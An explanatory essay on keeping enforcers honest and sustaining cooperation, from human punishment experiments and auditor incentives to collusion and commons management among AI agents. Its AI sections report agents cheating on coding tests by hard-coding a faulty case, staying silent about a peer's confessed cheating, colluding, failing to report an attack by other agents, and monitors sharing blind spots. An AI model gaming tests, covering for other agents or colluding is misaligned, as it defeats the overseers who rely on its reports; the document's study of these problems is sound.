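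People often punish others at their own expense, at least in laboratories, but the people they punish aren't always cheats. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same experiment with students in 16 cities and reported the results in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Students played in groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, every member had 20 tokens and could give some to a common project. Each token given returned 0.4 tokens to every member. Members could then spend tokens to punish each other, and each token spent took three from the person punished.

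In some cities, people punished almost only those who had given less than the punisher had. In others, they punished generous members, which the researchers call *antisocial punishment*, as heavily as stingy ones. When people could punish each other, the average gift ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to under 6 in Athens. In some cities, antisocial punishment cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment.

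Some of the antisocial punishment, in which people punished generous members of their group, was probably revenge by free riders who had lost tokens and guessed that those members were responsible. It was more common in countries with weak rule of law and weak norms against things like tax evasion. Sixteen cities are too few to show whether bad institutions cause antisocial punishment or the other way round. But the results are a reason not to give everyone the power to punish and assume that they will use it on cheats.

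### Bribing the inspector

The ten clients could instead hire an inspector, but the translator can then bribe her. In the inspection game, the translator's fine is 4 and the inspector earns 2 for each bad letter she reports. If the translator offers her 3 to keep quiet about one, both are 1 unit better off than if she had reported it. Any bribe between 2 and 4 leaves both better off. With a fine of 40, any bribe between 2 and 40 would do so, so the huge fines that make audits cheap in Becker's theory also make inspectors easier to corrupt.

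Letting the inspector keep the whole fine would remove the temptation, but she could then extort up to 4 units from an honest translator.

A supervisor might help. If the inspector's job is worth 10 units to her and the supervisor catches 20% of bribes, taking one means an expected loss of 2 units. She would also lose her reward of 2, so she would need a bribe of at least 4, and the translator has no reason to pay more than the fine. But the translator can also bribe the supervisor. After paying the inspector 2 for her lost reward, the translator has up to 2 left for the supervisor.

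### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz's Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), takes its title from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought husbands couldn't trust the guards they set over their wives. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

Hurwicz rejected the claim that an equilibrium enforces itself. An equilibrium guarantees only that no agent gains by switching to another legal move. Real agents can also make illegal moves, so the game they play is larger than the one the designer wrote down. In the law merchant model, for example, a cheat can pay damages or refuse to pay, but he can't bribe the judge.

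He thought the chain of guards could still end in several ways. Some enforcement needs no guard, like the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone who drives out the wrong way. He also thought there are people, though perhaps few, who dislike corruption and have enough power or standing to stop it in others. He called them *intervenors*. Voters can also dismiss officials who fail to control corrupt inspectors. Finally, guards can watch each other in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2.

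Hurwicz said that a circle of guards, each watching the next, works if the watching makes them truthful. This is a large assumption, because the guards may collude. Suppose three guards protect a treasure worth 12 units, and each guard's job is worth 3. A guard who steals alone loses both the treasure and his job when another guard reports him. But if all three steal the treasure together, each gets 4 and gives up a job worth 3.

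A reward for exposing the plan could prevent this. A guard who talks keeps his job, so any reward above 1 unit leaves him better off than his share of the treasure would. But somebody outside the circle has to pay it. Without a reward, the guards might not even need a plan, because a guard loses nothing by staying silent if no other guard reports him for it.

Hurwicz gives an example of success without intervenors. Staff at an agency took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who passed some of it to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests. Hurwicz thought it reasonable to believe the officials acted out of self-interest, because the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

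This example shows that the chain can end with selfish people, as long as exposing corruption benefits them more than joining it. It did here because someone higher up, or the public, valued honest officials. Olken's audits also reduced theft most where the village head faced re-election soon. But a single vote rarely decides an election, so when voters take the trouble to learn which officials are corrupt, most of the benefit goes to others.

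### How weak reputations can support strong incentives

*The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) argues that supporting an institution can be a much easier social dilemma than the one the institution solves. If so, reputation may be too weak to make people honest in trade directly, but strong enough to make them support an institution that makes them honest.

In rural Japan, each villager could gain a lot by overusing the communal forest, and others rarely noticed. So villages hired "detectives" to find and fine offenders. The detectives were easier to keep honest than the villagers, because a detective who took bribes or fined people unfairly was likely to be noticed and lose his reputation.

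In the model, long-lived traders meet customers who buy only once. Each round, a trader is equally likely to meet a customer or be asked to contribute to the institution. A customer who trusts a trader gives up 0.3 units, and the trader gains 2. A trader who works honestly gives up 0.3 units to do work worth 1 to the customer. A trader who contributes to the institution gives up 0.1. Later customers have a 25% chance of seeing how a trader treated the last customer and a 75% chance of seeing whether the trader contributed. These figures come from the illustration by Lie-Panis and colleagues or fall within the range they cover.

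Without an institution, cheating saves the trader 0.3. Customers notice cheating a quarter of the time, and only half of rounds bring a customer worth 2 units, so she loses at most 0.25 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.25 in the next round. Even a perfectly patient trader therefore cheats.

Now let the institution turn each unit it receives into three units of incentives, spending half on fines and half on monitoring. Suppose also that the traders' values of δ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model's formulas then give:

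| | Saved by cheating | Chance of being seen | Expected loss next round | Lowest δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade without the institution | 0.30 | 25% | 0.25 at most | None is enough |
| Contributing | 0.10 | 75% | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Trade with the institution | 0.17 | 68% | 0.57 | 0.30 |

In the model, about 85% of traders contribute. Their contributions fund a fine of 0.13 and raise the chance that customers see cheating to 68%, so about 70% of traders are honest. Traders contribute only because it makes later customers more willing to trust them.

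The argument requires several conditions:

- Contributing has to be cheaper and easier to observe than honest trade.
- Enough traders have to care about the future.
- A contribution has to be a good sign of honesty, so that customers gain by trusting contributors.
- The institution has to be efficient.

If the institution produced only a third of a unit of incentives from each unit it received, only traders with a δ of at least about 0.96 would be honest, which is fewer than 4% of them. A customer who risks 0.3 to gain 1 needs at least a 30% chance of honest treatment, so customers would no longer trust contributors. Traders would then stop contributing.

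This is probably the best case that self-interest can sustain every level of enforcement, because the chain ends with customers who look after their own interests. But Lie-Panis and colleagues leave for later work the possibility that people subvert the institution for their own gain. In the example, an enforcer who fails in her duty loses at most about 0.67 units of reputation, so a bribe of 1 unit would tempt her no matter how patient she was. Lie-Panis and colleagues recommend giving enforcement to a few specialists because their lapses are easier to spot. But a specialist can also let more offenders off, so each one is worth a larger bribe. The model also works only if customers can tell who contributed.

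### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In much of the world, firms choose and pay their own auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat used this system for factories with high pollution potential. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports, but nobody checked the reports much. Some audits sold for less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors presumably made up the numbers.

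Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the auditors' incentives in a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly selected half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
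- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technical agencies repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the readings matched these *back-checks*.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system reduced these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully in the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

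About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that the plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants improved most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

This is strong evidence that better incentives can make enforcers honest, and that those they inspect then behave better. Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each mattered, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy in the second year helped on its own.

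The study is also weaker evidence about whether the people overseeing the auditors would stay honest. The researchers helped run the system and wanted accurate data, a reason for honesty that might be missing in a permanent scheme. If the regulator ran the system alone, a plant might find it worthwhile to bribe the back-checkers or the official who assigns the auditors.

### When cheats cooperate

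Enforcers can also fail through *collusion*, which is cooperation among some agents at the expense of outsiders or of the rules' purpose. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) says that collusion is easier when a few parties deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, have a lot to gain, face few newcomers and can punish anyone who stops cooperating. Nearly all of these conditions would also help honest traders keep their bargains. In the study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms divided a market without exchanging messages, because each could see the other's output.

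By the same arithmetic, a watcher and the agent she watches can sustain a corrupt pact. Suppose the translator saves 1 unit a week by skimping and pays her regular auditor half of it to approve her letters. If she withholds one payment, she gains 0.5 now, but the auditor starts checking properly and the translator loses her 0.5 share every week from then on. She keeps paying if δ is at least one half, the same threshold as for two honest traders.

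Frequent rotation of auditors makes the pact less stable. At δ = 0.8, if there is a 40% chance each week that a new auditor takes over, the chance that the pair meet again is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the translator stops paying. But rotation would weaken honest cooperation between them just as much. Rotation also fails if auditors tell each other which translators pay, because each new auditor would then already know that she reliably pays bribes.

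Openness creates a similar difficulty, because publishing everyone's prices and bids helps outsiders catch corrupt officials but also lets cartel members check that nobody is undercutting them. Idowu and colleagues note that regulators often recommend sealed bids because a member can then undercut the others without their noticing in time to respond. A market for AI agents may therefore have to publish some information about its agents and hide other information from them.

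### Anti-collusion measures for AI agents

Governments have long had methods for fighting cartels, and Idowu and colleagues ask which of them would work on AI agents. Much of their paper is proposals that nobody has yet tested on groups of AI agents.

*Leniency* rewards the first member of a cartel to confess, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, it gave full immunity to MAN, which had revealed the cartel and would otherwise have paid about €1.2 billion. An AI platform could similarly waive the penalty for the first agent that stops colluding and hands over its logs, and reduce it for those that follow.

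Idowu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) to protect defectors from their former partners. Suppose two sellers each earn 3 units a round by colluding. One could earn 4 by undercutting the other once, but a price war would then cut both to 2 a round. With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, colluding is worth 15 and undercutting is worth 12. If the platform promises to top up the first defector's income to 3 whenever the other seller retaliates, undercutting is worth 16. In theory, both sellers then return to competitive prices and the platform never has to pay.

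Other proposals apply the ideas of whistleblowing, rotation and random audits:

- A platform could pay agents a bounty for reporting collusion among their peers, or run separate agents that do nothing but look for it.
- It could regularly change which agents deal with each other, which model versions they run on and how the overseers are set up. Using different models also helps, because copies of the same model may settle on the same collusive plan without communicating.
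- It could choose some interactions at random, replay them with communication between the agents reduced or removed, and see whether they still coordinate.

A bounty for reporting collusion has to exceed what an agent gains from colluding, but if it is too large, agents can take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect it. Rivals may also file false reports, as they did in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. An AI agent's report can be hard to check because the only evidence may be its own summary. Leniency also depends on the threat of later punishment, and whitewashing weakens that threat.

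Idowu and colleagues raise a more basic problem with leniency, which depends on the members of a cartel knowing they are in one. Pricing programs can learn through trial and error to keep prices high without anything in them that corresponds to an agreement, so they have nothing to confess. An auditor also can't easily distinguish these programs from ones that charge similar prices because they learned from similar data, or decide which program or developer to penalise.

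Scale is the hardest problem in keeping enforcers honest. People can't review millions of interactions a day, so other programs will have to do most of the monitoring. If the monitors run on the same model as the agents they watch, they may have the same blind spots, and a trick that fools one monitor could fool all of them.

### Whether AI agents report each other

Whistleblowing helps only if some agents are willing to do it. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested this willingness as part of an experiment on whether AI agents learn to cheat from each other. They formed 420 teams, each with three agents running on the same model and a fourth member whose messages they scripted. They used seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

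Each of the three agents had to write a short program that would pass five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, for example by wrongly treating 1900 as a leap year. An agent could pass all five only by cheating, for instance by making the program return the wrong answer in that one case. According to the prompt, this was the agent's fourth attempt and the team leader had criticised the first three.

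In a third of the teams, the scripted member said in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone did. In another third, it said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, and in the rest it stayed silent. Agents cheated 66.2% of the time after the confession, 55.7% after the honest message and 62.9% after silence. The messages affected only models that sometimes cheated and sometimes didn't.

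The researchers also told half of the teams that a human auditor was reading the chat. They expected these agents to mention the confession more often in their final reports. But 31.0% of the agents who were told about the auditor mentioned it, compared with 29.0% of those who weren't, a difference of about four agents with 210 in each group. The models differed widely in how often they reported the confession.

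Most agents kept quiet about a peer that had openly admitted cheating, and the presence of an auditor made little difference. But the test may understate their willingness to report. In the prompt, they were told to work alone and were never asked to report anyone. An agent that knew an auditor was reading the chat could reasonably assume the auditor had already seen the confession. Many agents had also cheated themselves, so they had a reason not to draw attention to cheating.

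The record outside the laboratory is worse. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators found only five or six that had considered raising the alarm and none that had done so, according to *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen sobre conductas*, a report by the Argentine news outlet Cadena 3.

It also describes two new hotlines where AI agents can report misconduct by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, who helped investigate the attack, built one for agents that can do little online except open web pages. The other, agenthotline.ai, takes reports from both people and agents and lets them choose whether to make their reports public.

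A hotline makes reporting easier, but doesn't reward or protect agents that use it. It may help agents that already want to report a peer but have no way to reach a person. An agent that cares only about finishing its own task would still have no reason to use it.

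## Whether cooperation lasts

Agents that cooperate today may stop later, even with honest enforcers. They may know when their dealings will end, or their partners may have seen so much of their work that one more lapse hardly changes anyone's opinion. A shared resource may shrink until it can't support everyone, and newcomers may not keep bargains that others made. A constraint that deals with one of these causes may do nothing about the others.

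### A known last week

Until now, the translator and the bookkeeper have not known which week would be their last. Suppose instead that they agree to trade for exactly ten weeks. Neither can retaliate after week ten, so both skimp in that week whatever has happened before. Both can foresee this in week nine, and since nothing they do then will change week ten, they skimp in week nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week. Each averages 1 unit a week instead of 2, and would do so even if they had agreed on ten thousand weeks. Game theorists call this argument *backward induction*.

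As the argument implies, the reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment almost never cooperated when the game had a known last round. People, however, often cooperate for part of such a game. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* that this can be rational if the players are slightly unsure of each other's options, motives or behaviour.

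Suppose the bookkeeper thinks there is a 10% chance that the translator always plays grim trigger, so that she will never be the first to cheat. Otherwise she is selfish. With n weeks left, if he skimps now he gets 3 this week and at most 1 in each later week, or n + 2 in total. He could instead work until she first skimps. That brings him 2n if she plays grim trigger. If she is selfish, it brings at least n − 1, because the worst she can do is skimp immediately. Working is better when

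0.1 × 2n + 0.9 × (n − 1) > n + 2, or n > 29.

He will therefore work as long as at least 30 weeks remain. A selfish translator who understands this will work too, because skimping would reveal that she is selfish and end a profitable trade early. Both will work for at least the first 70 weeks of a 100-week agreement and at least the first 970 weeks of a 1,000-week one, since the final period when cooperation is uncertain doesn't grow with the length of the agreement. If he thinks there is only a 1% chance that she is playing grim trigger, that period may last about 300 weeks.

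Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this model on people and found that it predicted their behaviour fairly well. Slight uncertainty about which round is last can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough.

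Constraints that act within the same week work even when traders know when their dealings will end. A contract that makes a cheat pay 1.5 units works as well in the last week as in the first. So does a fine, if someone can still collect it after the traders have parted. Holding a translator's deposit until someone has had the chance to check her last letter would make that possible.

### How a short memory helps

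Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) shows another way cooperation can last. The players are perfectly selfish and know the length of the game, but the complexity of their strategies is limited.

Researchers usually model such a player as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines the machine's next move, and the partner's move determines which state comes next. Grim trigger needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), cooperation is an equilibrium again if both players have at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds.

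The reason is that a machine needs memory to count. Suppose the bookkeeper plays grim trigger for 100 weeks. The translator's best plan is to work for 99 weeks and skimp in the last, which takes 100 states, one for each week. With only 50 states, she must start skimping by week 50 if she skimps at all. If she waits until then, she gains 1 unit that week and loses 1 in each of the 50 weeks that follow. With 99 states she can wait until week 99, but she only breaks even.

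Each trader benefits from the other's limits. The bookkeeper can rely on the translator in week 100, whatever the translator's motives, because the translator has lost count of the weeks. The translator would gain if she alone got a better memory, but if both traders did, both would be worse off.

Cooperation may not require players to run out of memory. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) points out that if using memory reduces a player's payoff at all, keeping track of the round number isn't worth it in a long enough game, and both players can use tit for tat. If memory reduces only one player's payoff, there is still an equilibrium in which the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. The weaker player loses 2 units in one week out of 100. This is much milder than what sceptics fear from abler agents, but the abler agent in this game can't do anything worse than skimp.

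Neyman's result also extends to much larger machines. The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* explains that in a game of a million rounds, machines with between a thousand and a trillion states can, roughly speaking, average more than 2.5 units a round when full cooperation is worth 3. In a game of n rounds, constant defection is the only equilibrium once both machines have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, which is about 6 × 10²⁹ states for 100 rounds.

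Machines with more states than rounds can count the rounds, so something else has to keep them from defecting at the end. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that cooperation in these models usually comes from "exhausting" the machine: the players follow a pattern so complicated that it uses all their computing power, and a little noise makes the pattern collapse. This seems a fair criticism of the results for large machines, but it doesn't affect the simpler point that an agent can't exploit the last round if it isn't keeping track of the rounds. However, any modern program can count to 100, so relying on agents to lose count gives little protection against a program whose owner wants it to cheat at the end.

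### How a good name wears out

A reputation can lose its effect even when there is no last round. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved this in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* for a long-lived seller whose customers see only noisy signals of her conduct.

Suppose the translator sells to a new client every week, and each client can see how all her earlier letters turned out. A careful letter turns out well 80% of the time and a sloppy one 40% of the time. Clients trust her if they think she is more likely than not to work carefully. Her payoff is 2 for careful work and 3 for sloppy work if they trust her, and 0 and 1 respectively if they don't. Clients also think she may be a *commitment type*, someone who always works carefully, even when sloppy work would benefit her more.

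A selfish translator has good reason to imitate the commitment type at first. Earlier work by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed that if she is patient enough, she can expect an average payoff close to 2 over her career. Cripps and colleagues asked whether she can keep imitating that type forever.

Suppose clients expected even a selfish translator to work carefully every time. A bad letter would then be equally likely from her or from a translator who is always careful, so clients would put it down to bad luck and think no worse of her. She would lose nothing by skimping, so she would skimp, and the clients' expectation would be wrong. In equilibrium, a selfish translator therefore has to skimp at least occasionally, and her clients know it. This simplest version of the argument assumes that behaviour depends only on clients' current opinion of her, but the full proof doesn't need that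 assumption.

Each lapse does very little damage to a translator's reputation. Suppose clients give her a 50% chance of being the commitment type, and think a selfish translator would skimp on one letter in ten. A bad letter lowers that chance to about 45%, and a good one raises it to about 51%. Skimping makes a bad letter 40 percentage points more likely, so skimping on one letter lowers the chance by only about 2 points on average.

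But the evidence accumulates over many letters. If she actually skimps on one in ten, clients will typically put the chance that she is the commitment type at about 8% after 500 letters and below 1% after 1,000. Her reputation falls so slowly that protecting it isn't worth the effort in any single week.

Her clients may keep trusting her at that point. Once they know what she is, she is back in an ordinary repeated game, where they can reward good letters with trust and withdraw it after bad ones. If she is patient, the most she can then get with these percentages is an average of 1.5 units a week, according to a formula from Cripps and colleagues. However, permanent skimping is also an equilibrium, and it brings her only 1 unit a week.

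The result depends on noise in what clients observe. If they saw exactly what the translator did, one sloppy letter would expose her, so she could have a reason to protect her reputation indefinitely. Patience delays the decline of her reputation but doesn't prevent it. Her early clients benefit from her good behaviour, while later ones get whatever she does once her reputation no longer matters to her. A study of a young market could therefore overestimate how long reputations last.

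### Ratings that forget

Cripps and colleagues suggest that an agent's reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing doubt about what the agent is like. For example, a translation agency might change hands from time to time without its clients knowing, so even a long record leaves them unsure about the current owner.

Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, found that a rating system can make reputations last by withholding information. In his model, buyers can't see past results, but a central body sees them all and announces one of a finite set of ratings each period. If there is some chance that the seller is a commitment type, a suitable rating system has an equilibrium in which she can expect nearly the payoff she would get by publicly committing herself, whatever has happened so far.

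Clients can keep a seller honest for longer when they know less about her record. If they see a full record of 10,000 letters, one more bad letter changes the share of good ones by about a hundredth of a percentage point. If they see only whether she has three, four or five stars, the same letter might take away a star, however long she has been in business. The stars also leave clients unsure about her type, so she still has a reputation to protect.

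Ekmekci's result has limits. If buyers are certain from the start that the seller is selfish, censoring the record can't improve on the best outcome available with a full record. Some rating systems also make almost all buyers better off at the seller's expense, so whoever designs the ratings decides who benefits. The central body also has to be honest, which again raises the problem of who monitors it.

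Related work also favours some forgetting. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) identifies a class of games in which a sufficiently patient player can profit from a reputation however little of the past its partners remember. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2018) models a market in which sellers' quality changes over time. When average quality is low, the market always breaks down if records are kept for ever, but deleting old records can keep it going because buyers become willing to give sellers another try. The best policy in the model keeps good records for a short time and bad ones for longer, but not for ever.

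Cairn, the reputation service for AI agents, discounts old praise and old complaints at the same rate. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, it would do better to let praise expire sooner than complaints.

### When the resource shrinks

Cooperation can also fail when nobody has cheated and everyone's record is accurate. After a drought or a fall in prices, an arrangement that suited everybody may no longer support them all. Researchers have studied this with LLM agents mainly through GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024.

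In GovSim's fishery, agents repeatedly choose how much to catch, and then they talk. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes runs of at most 12 simulated months, which end early if the fish run out. The original study also included a shared pasture and a pollution problem. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and that most of the failures occurred because models could not work out the long-term effects of taking too much. The models were from 2024, so the low survival rates are mainly of historical interest.

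In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added leaders and made the fishery less predictable. After each harvest, the remaining stock grows by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the lake's capacity. If eight agents share a full lake and the remaining stock doubles, each can take 6.25 units and the lake will refill.

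Prompts gave potential leaders one of four characters. An altruistic leader puts the group's catch before its own, a prosocial one aims for a good result for the group, an individualistic one looks after itself, and a competitive one tries to outdo the others. In the groups with elections, four candidates published their policies at the start of each cycle. The other agents voted, and the candidate with the most votes won. All the agents then chose their catches privately. Only the winner saw the true figures. It reported on them and opened the discussion, but could not limit anyone's catch.

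Other groups had one permanent leader or none. The researchers ran each arrangement ten times for up to six cycles, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some runs, they told agents that they could deceive each other. For three of the settings, the table shows the share of runs in which the fishery survived all six cycles.

| | GPT-4o, 8 agents, honest | GPT-4o, 8 agents, deception allowed | GPT-4.1, 20 agents, honest |
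|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Elected leaders, average | 63% | 57% | 90% |
| Permanent leaders, average | 53% | 42% | 47% |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Permanent altruistic leader | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Permanent individualistic leader | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Permanent competitive leader | 0% | 0% | 10% |

On average across all the experiments, groups with elections survived more than twice as long as groups without leaders. But in each of these three settings, a group with a permanent prosocial leader survived more often than the average group with elections. Elections mainly protect a group from being stuck with a bad leader. Voters usually chose the prosocial or altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often got no votes.

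The choice of candidates also mattered. When GPT-4o agents could deceive each other and three of the four candidates were individualistic or competitive, the fishery survived in only one of ten runs. In the 20-agent setting with GPT-4.1, the fishery survived every run with the same mix of candidates. One possible reason is that the candidates made up half of the smaller group but only a fifth of the larger one, so their own catches mattered less in the larger group.

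These results provide little evidence about self-interested agents, because the successful leaders were instructed to care about the group. But they suggest that once someone proposes a sensible plan, ordinary LLM agents will follow it even if there is no penalty for ignoring it.

### Agents that rewrite their own rules

A leader who can only persuade may not be enough when there is too little for everyone. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave agents the power to make binding laws. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds, and the stock left after each harvest doubles, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units a round, so the group needs 35. An agent that falls short draws on its savings, and when they run out it starves and leaves the game permanently.

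After each harvest, agents talk and can propose laws written as short Python programs. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the voters what it would do. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in later rounds. Laws can cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or expel a member.

Rehm compared governed groups with groups that could talk but not legislate, under three levels of scarcity:

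- In the standard game, the lake can supply 50 units a round, more than enough for everyone.
- In the game of duress, supply falls to 32.5. The average over the whole game is exactly what five agents need, so they have to save early on.
- In the fatal game, supply falls to 28, which is enough for only four agents.

He tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each, or 40 runs per condition. His main measure of success is whether the group completes all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Expelled members don't count as starved, so a group that throws out four of its five members can still succeed.

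| | Completed with no starvation: no laws / laws | Completed with at least one agent left: no laws / laws |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.5% / 75.0% | 72.5% / 85.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% / 5.0% | 20.0% / 22.5% |
| Fatal | 0.0% / 2.5% | 20.0% / 25.0% |

Rehm concludes that self-government helps when fish are plentiful, but the gain from 52.5% to 75.0% is not statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons he made (p = 0.21, or 0.035 uncorrected). The evidence that self-government fails when fish are scarce is much clearer.

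The agents proposed expelling members but almost never agreed to do it. Laws that would immediately expel a named agent made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of these passed. In the fatal game, 91 of the 118 such proposals would have removed at least two agents, although a well-stocked lake could still have fed four. Agents that a law would remove voted for it 6% of the time, and those it would spare voted for it only 18% of the time.

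Rehm took one law from a run and put different versions of it to a vote. How the law worked affected the votes more than what it did. When the preview named an agent who would have to leave at once, 8.3% voted for it. When the expulsion depended on a condition being met in a later round, so that the preview named nobody, 54.7% did. Most voters who saw this version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they hadn't overlooked it. A rule about who must give way in a crisis may therefore be easier to agree on before anyone knows whom it will affect. But these were single votes, and they don't show that groups with such laws would last longer.

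The agents were also inconsistent about sacrificing themselves. In the fatal game, 91% accepted their own removal after a sentence about their duty to the community, but only 2.5% did after one about acting in their own interest. The lower figure is the relevant one for reliably self-interested agents.

The success rate in the fatal game was 2.5%, and it rose under each of three changes. Letting the agents reason at length raised it to 27.5%, and all 11 successful groups had removed members. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised it to 15%, though that increase could be due to chance. Starting with 100 units in the treasury also raised it to 27.5%, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. At the lowest supply the group is 7 units short each round, so 100 units would last 14 rounds. Most groups with a treasury still failed, because they had to pass a law before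 they could spend it.

Dealing with a shock takes an institution that can change its rules in time, preferably with savings to spend while it does so, because records and audits can't replace missing fish. Ostrom's condition that users help make the rules seems insufficient without something like this, since Rehm's agents met the condition and still starved.

### When the members change

GovSim's agents stay the same throughout, while real communities have to outlast their members. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied this kind of turnover in 2024 with generations of LLM agents playing a donation game. The agents with the most resources at the end of each generation survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before forming their own. Cooperation grew over the generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but not among GPT-4o agents. Results also varied between runs of the same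 model, so a good start seems to have mattered.

Selection that at first favors cooperation can later favor defection. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, pointed out that cooperation did well in Axelrod's best-known evolutionary simulation partly because the set of permitted strategies left no equilibrium of pure defection. In Nachbar's own simulations, which removed this restriction, defectors eventually wiped out cooperation, but partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first and would have looked stable to anyone who stopped watching then. The nearly full cooperation in CoopEval's simulated populations, where no new strategies could enter, may also be less stable than it looks.

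Cooperation in human commons has lasted much longer. The lasting arrangements that Ostrom described in *Governing the Commons* were all more than a century old, and the oldest was more than 1,000 years old. Villagers in Törbel, Switzerland, had been managing their Alpine pastures under written rules since 1483. A rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows up the mountain in summer as they could feed through the winter. That limit worked for any family in any generation, and neighbours could check it by counting cows.

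Faulkner and colleagues' fisheries ran for at most six cycles and Rehm's for at most 12 rounds. Even a 90% chance of surviving six cycles is modest by Ostrom's standards, because if the risk stayed the same in every cycle, the chance of surviving 100 would be about 17%. The risk might fall as agents settled into good habits or rise as they found loopholes, and these runs are too short to show which. Liu and colleagues' games lasted up to 500 rounds, about one for every summer since Törbel's first written rules, but the same two players played throughout.

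Turnover most disrupts arrangements that depend on particular partners. A threat to stop trading with the translator means little to her successor, and two agents that cooperate because they run on the same model may stop when one owner switches models. Institutions withstand turnover better, because newcomers can read the rules and face the same penalties as everyone else. Institutions still have to decide whom to admit and on what terms, as Ostrom's lasting commons did. In a market for AI agents, they may have to do this constantly, since an owner can replace all its agents in an afternoon.
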